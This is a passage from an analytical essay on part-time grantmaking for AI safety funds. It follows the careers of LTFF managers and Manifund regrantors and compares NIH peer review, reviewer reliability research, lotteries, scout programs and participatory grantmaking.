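| Founding or running a fund or funding platform | 1: Habryka | 1: Abramovitch (alongside his main job) |
| New work in research, operations or business | 3: Gleave, Hubinger, Zhang | 4: Araujo, Aschenbrenner, Becker, Weinberg |
| No sign of a change | 0 | 12: Chen, Gleave, Hendrycks, Hobbhahn, Hubinger, Hume, Kidd, Larsen, Leech, Nanda, Ngo, Perez |
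| Moved from full-time to part-time grantmaking | 1: Parikh | 0 |
| Not traced | 5: Fallshaw, Kagan, Toner, Wage, Zhu | 2: Bates, Mangla |

The table covers 28 people, counting Gleave and Hubinger once each although they appear in both columns. Seven are untraced, which doesn't necessarily mean they left the field. Helen Toner, for example, is a well-known AI policy researcher, but she counts as untraced because the funders' announcements and lists don't include what she did after leaving the committee.

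Of the 21 people with a known later job, only Bergal is now a full-time grantmaker at another funder. Zhang worked full-time at EA Funds for a while, partly on its communications, and is now a visiting scholar at Forethought. Chen runs a grantmaking charity, but he founded it before he became one of its regrantors.

Two out of 21 is a low rate, but it doesn't show that the training failed, because many of these people already ran organisations or research teams and probably never looked for a program officer job. Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund also chose people partly because their other work taught them about the field.

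Some people moved the other way. Parikh was once EA Funds' only full-time employee and now advises its AI fund part-time. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Future Fund's team before becoming a Manifund regrantor, and later founded Situational Awareness, an investment firm. Matt Putz, whom Manifund would like to recruit as a regrantor, left a grantmaking job at Coefficient Giving and now leads human data work at METR.

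EA Funds' other committees provide two better examples of people moving into full-time grantmaking. Max Daniel joined the EA Infrastructure Fund in March 2021, became its chair later that year, and joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. EA Funds announced Karolina Sarek as one of three new managers of its Animal Welfare Fund in 2019. In 2021 she was still working at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, and she later became the fund's full-time head. Her years on the committee very likely helped her get that job.

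A list of careers can't show what these people would have done without the part-time role. EA Funds could get better evidence from its 2021 recruitment, when at least 59 of the 66 new applicants didn't get a regular place. If the rejected applicants later became program officers at the same rate as the successful ones, the role probably made little difference. The Future Fund divided people partly at random into regrantors and grant recommenders, so someone with the private list of names could also compare the later careers of those two groups.

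### Four different paths

**Asya Bergal** moved from part-time to full-time grantmaking and did both for two and a half years. She had been a fund manager for about nine months when EA Funds announced in March 2021 that she would chair the fund and had recently accepted a job at Open Philanthropy. Claire Zabel, who later supervised her there, was on the four-person committee that appointed the fund's managers. The committee used work tests, interviews and references, so Zabel had a chance to learn how Bergal evaluated grants.

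But Open Philanthropy already knew Bergal, who had worked there as a research analyst for one autumn before joining the fund. Both employers were also looking for similar skills, and EA Funds let applicants submit work from an earlier Open Philanthropy application in place of its own test. The fund role plausibly helped Bergal get the later job at Open Philanthropy, but its effect could have been small, and Bergal might have been hired without it.

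Working at the Long-Term Future Fund had a clearer effect on how Bergal did her job at Open Philanthropy. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, she wrote that it led her to push her Open Philanthropy team to make grants faster, simplify its systems and investigate some areas sooner. When EA Funds and Open Philanthropy separated their staff in 2023, EA Funds said it probably wouldn't again let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy, as Bergal had.

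**Joel Becker** moved from regranting into research. Manifund cites him as someone who started as a regrantor in 2023 and joined METR's technical staff in 2025, where he co-wrote some of its most discussed work. He has since moved to Anthropic. His career fits Manifund's claim that regrantors go on to jobs in AI safety, but it isn't an example of a regrantor becoming a program officer.

It's also unclear whether regranting got Becker the job. It may have helped by giving him a reason to meet people across the field and a public record of his reasoning. But METR hired him for technical work about two years later, and Manifund doesn't claim that METR considered his grants. Manifund had picked him because it thought he was promising, and promising people often find good jobs without regranting. He kept making grants alongside his research.

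**Marcus Abramovitch** gained more responsibility for grants without making them his main job. Manifund describes him as a former hedge fund manager who is now a statistician at Mechanize, and he has led the Falcon Fund since April 2026. His earlier part-time grantmaking very plausibly led to this role. Manifund hosts the new fund, had watched him make grants since 2023, and cites his early support for Timaeus, Joseph Bloom and Apollo Research. His background in investing may have helped too, since Manifund thinks good investors and good grantmakers need many of the same skills.

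His case suggests that a good record may lead more easily to a larger part-time role than to a salaried one. Manifund says it wants the amount people have to give to depend more on how good their past grants were. Its 2026 list includes Zhang partly because of the Long-Term Future Fund's early grant to Manifold Markets, though Manifund admits it may be biased about that grant. Chen worked at Manifold Markets before founding Manifund.

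**Oliver Habryka** joined the Long-Term Future Fund's committee in 2018 and was its longest-serving member when the fund closed. He moved from judging applications to building Lightcone Commons, a system that lets other people judge them. His experience on the committee was probably useful, since Lightcone Commons attracts many of the same small, early projects.

But Habryka was already running LessWrong when EA Funds reappointed him in 2021, and he had previously organised conferences and worked as strategic director at the Centre for Effective Altruism's US branch. He had also helped develop the S-Process, on which Lightcone Commons is based, and he says a dispute over the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules prompted him to start the platform. His years as a fund manager may have shaped it, but they don't seem to be the main reason it exists.

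### What the work can teach

Part-time grantmakers practise making decisions with limited time and information. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund also had to turn down most applicants, including people with reasonable plans. Regrantors get less practice at rejecting people because they can ignore a proposal without refusing it. They may learn more about finding projects. For example, Becker offered money to Rob Long, and Nanda asked Forethought to apply.

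Grantmakers learn more when someone comments on their decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund said in 2021 that its guest managers would work under close supervision. Two years later, a former manager recalled relatively little training or guidance, and managers rarely discussed grants with each other. With so little feedback, a manager could approve many applications without learning which approvals were mistakes.

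Employers can check a Manifund regrantor's record. For example, anyone can see which projects Abramovitch funded and read some of his reasons. A Long-Term Future Fund manager's record is harder to assess because the public database doesn't show who recommended each grant. A former manager who wrote detailed explanations, as Habryka did in 2019, has much more to show an employer.

Part-time work gives people less experience with large grants. According to Coefficient Giving's 2026 job advertisement, *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks*, each grantmaker on the team directs more than $10 million a year on average, and many direct over $50 million in their first year. A regrantor with $100,000 handles less than 1% of that average, and a Long-Term Future Fund manager responsible for $1.5 million handles less than 15%.

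Larger grants also require different work. A program officer may need to judge whether an organisation's leaders can manage thirty people, to agree on a three-year budget, and to deal with the consequences if the plan goes badly. A part-time grantmaker working five hours a month has little time for this. According to the former manager, the Long-Term Future Fund often relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion of ambitious new organisations, so its managers got the least practice at the decisions that matter most at a large foundation.

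Coefficient's grantmakers also design funding programs, recruit founders and help set strategy, and the more senior ones manage colleagues. Regrantors don't have to persuade a superior to support their plans. That freedom helps them make grants quickly, but they may arrive at a foundation with little idea of how to get a difficult grant approved.

### What employers ask for

In its 2026 advertisement, Coefficient said its biggest constraint was people, not money. It was hiring at four levels of seniority, and its general requirements didn't include grantmaking experience. It wanted people who knew about catastrophic risks from AI or biotechnology, took initiative, judged people and organisations well, and wrote clearly. Part-time grantmaking could help someone develop or demonstrate all of these, but so could running a research project.

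Some of Coefficient's teams wanted more specific experience. The China specialist had to speak fluent Mandarin, and the AI policy team was especially interested in people who had worked in government, at a think tank or at an AI company. One of its specialist profiles did mention funding experience, describing a political strategist who had run or funded advocacy campaigns on particular issues.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which now houses EA Funds, gave grantmaking experience a little more weight. *Head of the Long-Term Future Fund*, its 2026 advertisement for someone to relaunch the fund, listed such experience as valuable but not as a minimum requirement. *Associate Program Officer, Transformative AI Fund*, the centre's advertisement from that August, listed grantmaking experience as a bonus. In both, investing, policy advising or research leadership could substitute for it.

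Applicants for either job had to complete two test tasks, so people who had never made a grant could show that they reasoned well about one. Experienced part-time grantmakers would presumably find the tasks more familiar. The associate also needed to tell "a weak proposal from an unfamiliar one", a skill that reading hundreds of applications might improve. The position paid about $147,000 in the US, including retirement contributions, and the Centre was willing to hire someone more junior for less.

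Experience may matter more in the hiring decision than in the job advertisement. The Centre hired Lundin to head the fund, and EA Funds said he had led Astralis's AI grantmaking and a group of donors called the Meta Charity Funders. He had also worked in venture capital. He did not come from the Long-Term Future Fund's committee.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was advertising for two program officers on its AI resilience team as of 1 November 2026. Manifund's funder bulletin gives the titles, AI Model Safety and AI Resources, but not the requirements. In July, the foundation hired Michael Belinsky, who had led the AI safety program at Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds scientific research. This suggests that it values professional experience, though one hire doesn't show what it wants from other candidates.

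Recent hires elsewhere have come from varied backgrounds. According to Coefficient Giving's staff biography *Abbey Chaver*, Chaver managed technical products at several startups before joining in 2025. She has the same title as Bergal and works on the same team. Coefficient Giving's *Samantha Wright* describes a senior program officer who had funded climate communications at another foundation. Oscar Delaney was a strategy researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and now makes AI policy grants at the foundation Macroscopic.

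None of these three descriptions mentions a part-time grantmaking role, but short biographies leave things out. For example, Coefficient Giving's page *Asya Bergal* lists her earlier work as a researcher, trader and software engineer, but not the fund she chaired.

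## Volunteer panels and participatory grantmaking outside AI safety

Science funders relied on part-time outsiders to judge grants long before AI safety funders did. The largest such arrangement is at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) put NIH's annual budget at $30.3 billion and reported that over 80% of it went to grants reviewed by panels of scientists. NIH pays these reviewers for their time, but they earn their living from their own research.

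A smaller group of funders practises participatory grantmaking, in which people from the community a fund wants to help decide who gets the money.

### How an NIH study section works

A study section is a panel of scientists who judge applications in one area of research. An application goes through these steps:

1. NIH staff send the application to one of NIH's institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute, and to a study section. A staff member called the scientific review officer assigns it to at least three members of the panel.
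2. Each assigned reviewer writes a critique and gives the application a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).
3. The officer averages the preliminary scores. The panel traditionally discusses only the better half of its applications.
4. At the meeting, members with a conflict of interest leave the room. The assigned reviewers state their scores and explain them. NIH's *Study Section Chair's Discussion Cheat Sheet* (2025) allows the first reviewer three to four minutes and the second two to three. The rest of the panel then joins in.
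5. The assigned reviewers announce their final scores. Everyone else scores privately, and members who go outside the announced range are expected to tell the panel. NIH averages all the scores and multiplies by ten, so the best possible result is 10 and the worst is 90.
6. The institute's program staff draw up a funding plan. An advisory council advises the institute's director, who makes the final decision, as a guide for applicants from the University of Oregon (2020) explains.

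In a panel of twenty, seventeen of the voters didn't write a critique. They have usually heard about 15 minutes of discussion and tend to follow the assigned reviewers closely, so the three reviewers have most of the influence. By Zhang's account, about three people also scored a typical application at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

About half of NIH's institutes used to set a payline, a score that normally guaranteed funding. NIH (2025) told them to stop relying on paylines, starting with the January 2026 council round. Directors now weigh scores and critiques against the institute's priorities and budget, the applicant's career stage and the geographic spread of grants.

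NIH argues that a single average wastes much of what reviewers write and say. That is fair, but a payline also let outsiders see when an institute had passed over a highly rated application. The change makes study sections more like the recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose numbers a funder can overrule. At the LTFF, by contrast, the average score usually determined whether an application was funded.

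Political control over federal grants has also increased. The Research Policy Dispatch, a newsletter, describes an August 2025 executive order on these grants and cites reporting that political appointees can now delay or override awards, even for top-scoring applications. The White House budget office and the National Science Foundation (NSF) later proposed new grant rules, which drew more than half a million comments. Congress has put those rules on hold while a temporary budget law from September 2026 is in effect, according to Education Week's *The Future of Education Research* (2026).

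The panels have less time for discussion. After the 2025 lapse in federal funding left a backlog, NIH (2025) expected to review nearly 100,000 applications in a year, and it cut the share that panels discuss from about half to 30–35%. Applications in the middle third can still be funded without discussion. UCSF's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* notes that NIH extended these measures through the October 2026 council round.

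In August 2026 NIH also proposed reporting broad categories instead of the panels' numerical scores. Applicants would still see the written critiques and the scores for individual criteria. NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) presents the change as a way to draw attention to the critiques. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS, 2026) opposed it, and the Open Research Funders Group published its concerns on 3 November, three weeks after comments closed.

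### Do reviewers agree?

NIH doesn't let researchers watch real study sections, so a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison simulated them. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers judged 25 real applications for cancer research. NIH had eventually funded all 25, but the team used the original, rejected versions of nine.

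The reviewers did not agree about which applications were better. Estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Individual reviewers were consistent in giving worse scores when they listed more weaknesses, but one reviewer might give a 2 and another a 4 for the same number of weaknesses.

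The 2017 paper, apparently based on the same exercise, shows what happened when the reviewers met in the four panels the team had assigned them to. In this table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
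| Whole panel, final | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion increased agreement within each panel but not between panels. One application got final scores of 20, 29 and 50 from three panels, while the fourth rated it too low to discuss. Only twelve applications were discussed by more than one panel, so the figures in the last column are rough.

The recordings suggest how panels come to score the same application differently. In one meeting, three reviewers had each settled on a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems. All three changed to a 5, and the panel's final score was 50. Another panel gave the same application a 30.

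A funder that sees only the final scores would think its panel had reached a reliable judgement. The LTFF's second readers had a similar problem. They usually checked an investigator's evaluation instead of first making their own, so their seldom disagreeing is weak evidence that the investigator was right.

### The reply to the zero

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argued that the 2018 result was weak evidence about NIH review as a whole, because the Wisconsin team's applications were all good enough for NIH to fund, at least after revision. Similarly, judges who see only Olympic finalists will disagree about who is best, even though they could easily tell a finalist from a beginner.

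Erosheva and her co-authors studied 2,076 NIH applications from the full range of quality and found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. The estimate fell to zero once they removed about the bottom third of applications. A second set of applications, from AIBS, showed almost the same pattern.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases when it was poor, but in only 33–35% when it was among the best. The agreement on poor applications suggests that peer review is not random. But a funder who can pay for only the best fifth of applications has to choose among the ones that reviewers struggle to separate.

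In the newest large study, *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was slightly lower, ranging from 0.18 to 0.29.

If one review has reliability *r*, and reviewers judge independently, the average of *n* reviews has reliability *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The table applies this formula to three of the published values. A common standard for "good" reliability is 0.75.

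| Independent reviewers | Norway, lowest (0.18) | Norway, highest (0.29) | NIH (0.34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 14 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

If a single review has a reliability of 0.3 and scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers who independently pick the best 20% of the same applications would agree on only about a third of their picks, compared with a fifth by chance. Two separate teams of three would agree on a little under half.

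Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement among specialists than among general panel members, though they had expected less. Reviewers who had to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. These findings might lend some support to the former LTFF manager who wanted colleagues with more hours and less expertise. But reviewers can agree and still be wrong, and specialists may disagree because they notice problems others miss.

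Training doesn't look like an easy way to get reviewers to agree. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits such as harsh scoring, and a review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training found no clear evidence that any method worked.

Some funders report much better agreement among reviewers. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that in the European Union's Marie Curie fellowship program, groups of experts, usually three, agreed closely even before they talked. Part of the reason may be that most of the proposals were strong and got similar high scores, which would make the agreement less useful for choosing between them.

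It is also unclear how well scores predict results. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports a weak link, but studies like this usually count papers and citations, which are poor measures of a new or risky idea.

### The hours it takes

*Piloting and Evaluating NSF Science Lottery Grants*, a policy proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), reports that applicants for NSF grants spend an average of 116 hours writing each proposal and submit about 2.3 proposals for every award, or about 267 hours per award. IFP also puts the loss at nearly 45% of researchers' time, but 267 hours is only 13% of a 2,000-hour working year, so the larger figure must include other work or several awards a year.

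LTFF applicants spent far less time. Each application took one to four hours, and the fund received about five applications for each grant, so applicants spent about 5 to 21 hours in total per grant awarded. But the grants averaged only about $35,000. At the upper estimate, LTFF applicants spent as much time per dollar awarded as NSF applicants would for a $450,000 award.

Reviewing an application takes much more time at NIH than it did at the LTFF. According to Pier and colleagues, a member of a regular study section may have to review nine or ten applications. If each critique takes four hours (an assumption, since NIH says only that reviewers spend "many hours"), the three critiques of an application take twelve. A 15-minute discussion among twenty people adds five person-hours, for a total of 17. In 2022–23, the LTFF's managers had at most about three and a half hours between them for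 each application, even if six of them each worked ten hours a week.

### Golden tickets

Panels that average their members' scores tend to reject proposals that divide opinion. A golden ticket lets a reviewer fund one proposal per call without anyone else's agreement. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) describes it as a way to protect risky, unusual or niche ideas.

Denmark's Villum Foundation tried golden tickets in 2017, and the NSF has since started a pilot. Science|Business reports that a sizable proportion of Villum's successful projects would not have won money from a committee that needed consensus, so the tickets did change decisions. This doesn't show whether the ticket projects achieved more than the ones they replaced. Villum also made applications anonymous in its 2017 trial, which may have changed what people proposed.

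A golden ticket gives a reviewer some of a regrantor's freedom, with tighter limits. If ten reviewers each have one ticket and the budget covers forty grants, tickets can decide at most a quarter of the grants. Reviewers also cannot use a ticket to fund a researcher who hasn't applied.

At the LTFF, such a device would have been most useful in 2019, when the managers still tried to reach consensus.

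### Scouts with their own budgets

Science also has regrantors, though usually under another name. In a January 2023 report on early-stage science funding, Asparouhova (2023) profiled the Future Fund's regranting program and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants alongside several programs for scientists.

One of these, the Hypothesis Fund, makes seed grants for research on threats to people's health and the planet, typically before a scientist has preliminary data. It began in 2022 with 17 scouts, who had 12 months to find early ideas from other researchers. University of Illinois' *New Funding Effort Will Deploy a Corps of Scientist 'Scouts'* (2022) gives the sum they could award as $300,000 but does not make clear whether this was for each scout or for all of them. The scouts therefore had either $5.1 million in total or an average of less than $18,000 each. The PCLB Foundation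 (2025) gave the fund $1.05 million for general support in 2025.

*Science Angels*, a 2021 proposal that its author later carried out, gave scientists $50,000 to $100,000 each to fund projects on Experiment, a research crowdfunding site, over a year. Those budgets are close to the ones Manifund proposed for 2026. Neither program seems to have published a comparison with ordinary grants, so they show that scientists will do this work and donors will pay for it, but provide little evidence of how well scouts choose.

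### Applicants who review each other

In distributed review, each applicant must score some of the other applications, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applicants. This would have appealed to the LTFF in 2022.

In 2013, the NSF tried having applicants to a sensors program review one another's proposals. Each applicant reviewed seven, and those whose rankings came close to everyone else's got a small bonus for their own proposal. The bonus discouraged applicants from marking down their rivals, but it also gave them a reason to guess the popular opinion instead of stating their own.

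Astronomers have gone furthest with distributed review, in which applicants review each other's proposals, because they request far more telescope time than is available. In 2018 the European Southern Observatory asked 172 volunteers who had applied for telescope time to review eight proposals each, alongside its ordinary panels. The volunteers' assessments agreed with the panels' about as well as could be expected, given how much panel members disagree among themselves. ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, has used distributed review for most of its proposals since 2021.

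A method that chooses the same proposals as a panel for less money is an improvement if the panel chooses well, but matching the panel's choices would be a poor argument to a funder that thinks its panels are too cautious.

### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can't reliably rank the applications near the cutoff, a funder can use a partial lottery. Reviewers first remove the weak applications, and sometimes fund the clear favourites, before the funder picks at random from the rest.

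The Health Research Council of New Zealand has chosen some of its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional health research, by lottery since 2013. When Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants in 2020, 63% of the 126 who replied found this acceptable, but only 40% wanted lotteries for other kinds of grants. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when its panels can't separate applications near the cutoff. The British Academy has used a partial lottery for its small research grants since 2022.

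Lotteries save panels from arguing over tiny differences, but they save applicants little work if the form stays as long as before. They also create a fair comparison group, which no panel can provide. The winners and losers of a draw differ only by luck, so a funder that follows both can measure what its money achieved. IFP wanted the NSF to run a trial of this kind. Such a trial takes years and many grants, and funders have so far learned more from existing lotteries about whether applicants accept them than about scientific results.

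### When the people affected decide

Participatory funders object that foundations give money to communities whose members have no say in how it is spent, whereas scientists who criticise panels mostly think that panels pick the wrong projects.

Some participatory funds appoint a committee made up entirely of community members, and others mix community members with donors or staff. FRIDA, which supports groups of young feminists, has let applicants vote on each other's proposals, much as in distributed review. Asking people for advice usually doesn't count as participatory grantmaking, because the funder can ignore it.

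The Disability Rights Fund, a US charity that began in 2008, supports organisations run by disabled people, mainly in poorer countries, so that they can press their governments to carry out the UN convention on disability rights. Disabled activists and donor representatives sit on the committee that decides on grants, and staff prepare the applications. In the fund's early years, the activists came from an advisory panel to which disability organisations nominated members. A sister organisation funds lobbying that US law would restrict if a charity paid for it.

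When activists and donors serve on a committee together, activists can explain why a small, little-known group matters, and donors learn things that a written report would leave out. But an activist may hesitate to contradict a government agency that pays for most of the budget. A committee with deaf and blind members may also need to pay for interpreters and documents in several formats. If the fund spends too little on these, it will hear mainly from the members who need them least.

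From 2012, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, had a committee of nine volunteers review the annual budgets of national Wikimedia organisations. Contributors elected five members and the foundation's board appointed four, all for two-year terms, and the board made the final decisions. In 2021 the foundation moved these decisions to seven regional committees of volunteers so that, for example, people in Latin America would judge projects in Latin America. Staff advise the committees and decide on the smallest grants themselves.

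Conflicts of interest are unavoidable on these committees, since the people best qualified to judge a region's projects often belong to the groups that run them. Members have to stay out of decisions on their own organisations, but this doesn't stop two members from being generous to each other's groups. This is harder to prevent in smaller communities.

The evidence on participatory grantmaking consists mostly of case studies and participants' reports. These often describe more trust in the funder and grants to groups that a distant foundation would have missed. Evaluations of the Disability Rights Fund have looked mainly at what its grantees achieved, such as changes in national law, so they don't separate the effect of who chose the grants from the effect of the money. No trial seems to have compared the decisions of a community committee and ordinary staff on similar applications.

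Many supporters would consider such a trial irrelevant, because they think disabled people should control money spent in their name even if professionals would choose slightly better projects. AI safety programs choose part-time grantmakers for their judgement and knowledge of the field, and don't claim that they have a similar right to control the money. There would therefore be little reason to let these grantmakers decide if they chose badly.

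### What a small AI safety fund could use

The findings on reliability probably apply to AI safety, because nothing about the field makes its proposals easier to judge than those in cancer research. A score from one fund manager should count as a noisy measurement, and a difference of a few tenths of a point near the LTFF's threshold meant very little. The exact figures may not carry over, because the LTFF also received some hopeless applications, and a wide range of quality makes reviewers look more reliable. Among the plausible applications, its managers may have agreed no better than NIH's reviewers do.

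The easiest improvement would be to have two people score an application before either sees the other's opinion. If reviewers agreed with each other as much as NIH's do, this would raise reliability from 0.34 to 0.51. A fund could do this only for applications that pass a first look, since reviewers already agree fairly well about the bad ones.

A full study section would cost too much. At $100 an hour, 17 hours of review comes to $1,700 per application. With five applications per grant, the fund would spend $8,500 on review to give our researcher $25,000.

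Distributed review needs many applicants with the same deadline, so it doesn't suit a fund that accepts applications at any time. It could work in an open round like grantmaking.ai's, which attracted 581 applications. The organisers would still have to screen out harmful projects themselves, because an applicant with seven proposals to score has little reason to investigate the dangers of each.

A lottery among borderline applications would be easier to try. Suppose a fund has forty applications it can't separate and money for twenty. If its scores are mostly noise at that level, drawing lots would choose about as well, and the fund would learn what happened to twenty similar people who got no grant. Twenty people in each group are too few to detect rare successes, but enough to find out whether most of the unfunded applicants did the work anyway. Before the draw, a hits-based funder should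 take out any project that even one manager is excited about.

The argument for participatory grantmaking is the hardest to transfer to AI safety. If advanced AI endangers everyone, the affected community is all of humanity, including people not yet born, and no committee can represent it the way disabled activists can represent disabled people. A panel of AI safety researchers would represent the applicants, a small and unusual part of the public.

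Participatory funds have experience making decisions when everybody knows everybody, a problem AI safety funders share. A fund can adopt fixed terms and written recusal rules whatever its view of who deserves to decide. In 2021 the LTFF limited its managers' terms to two years, but Habryka, who was reappointed that year, stayed until the fund closed.
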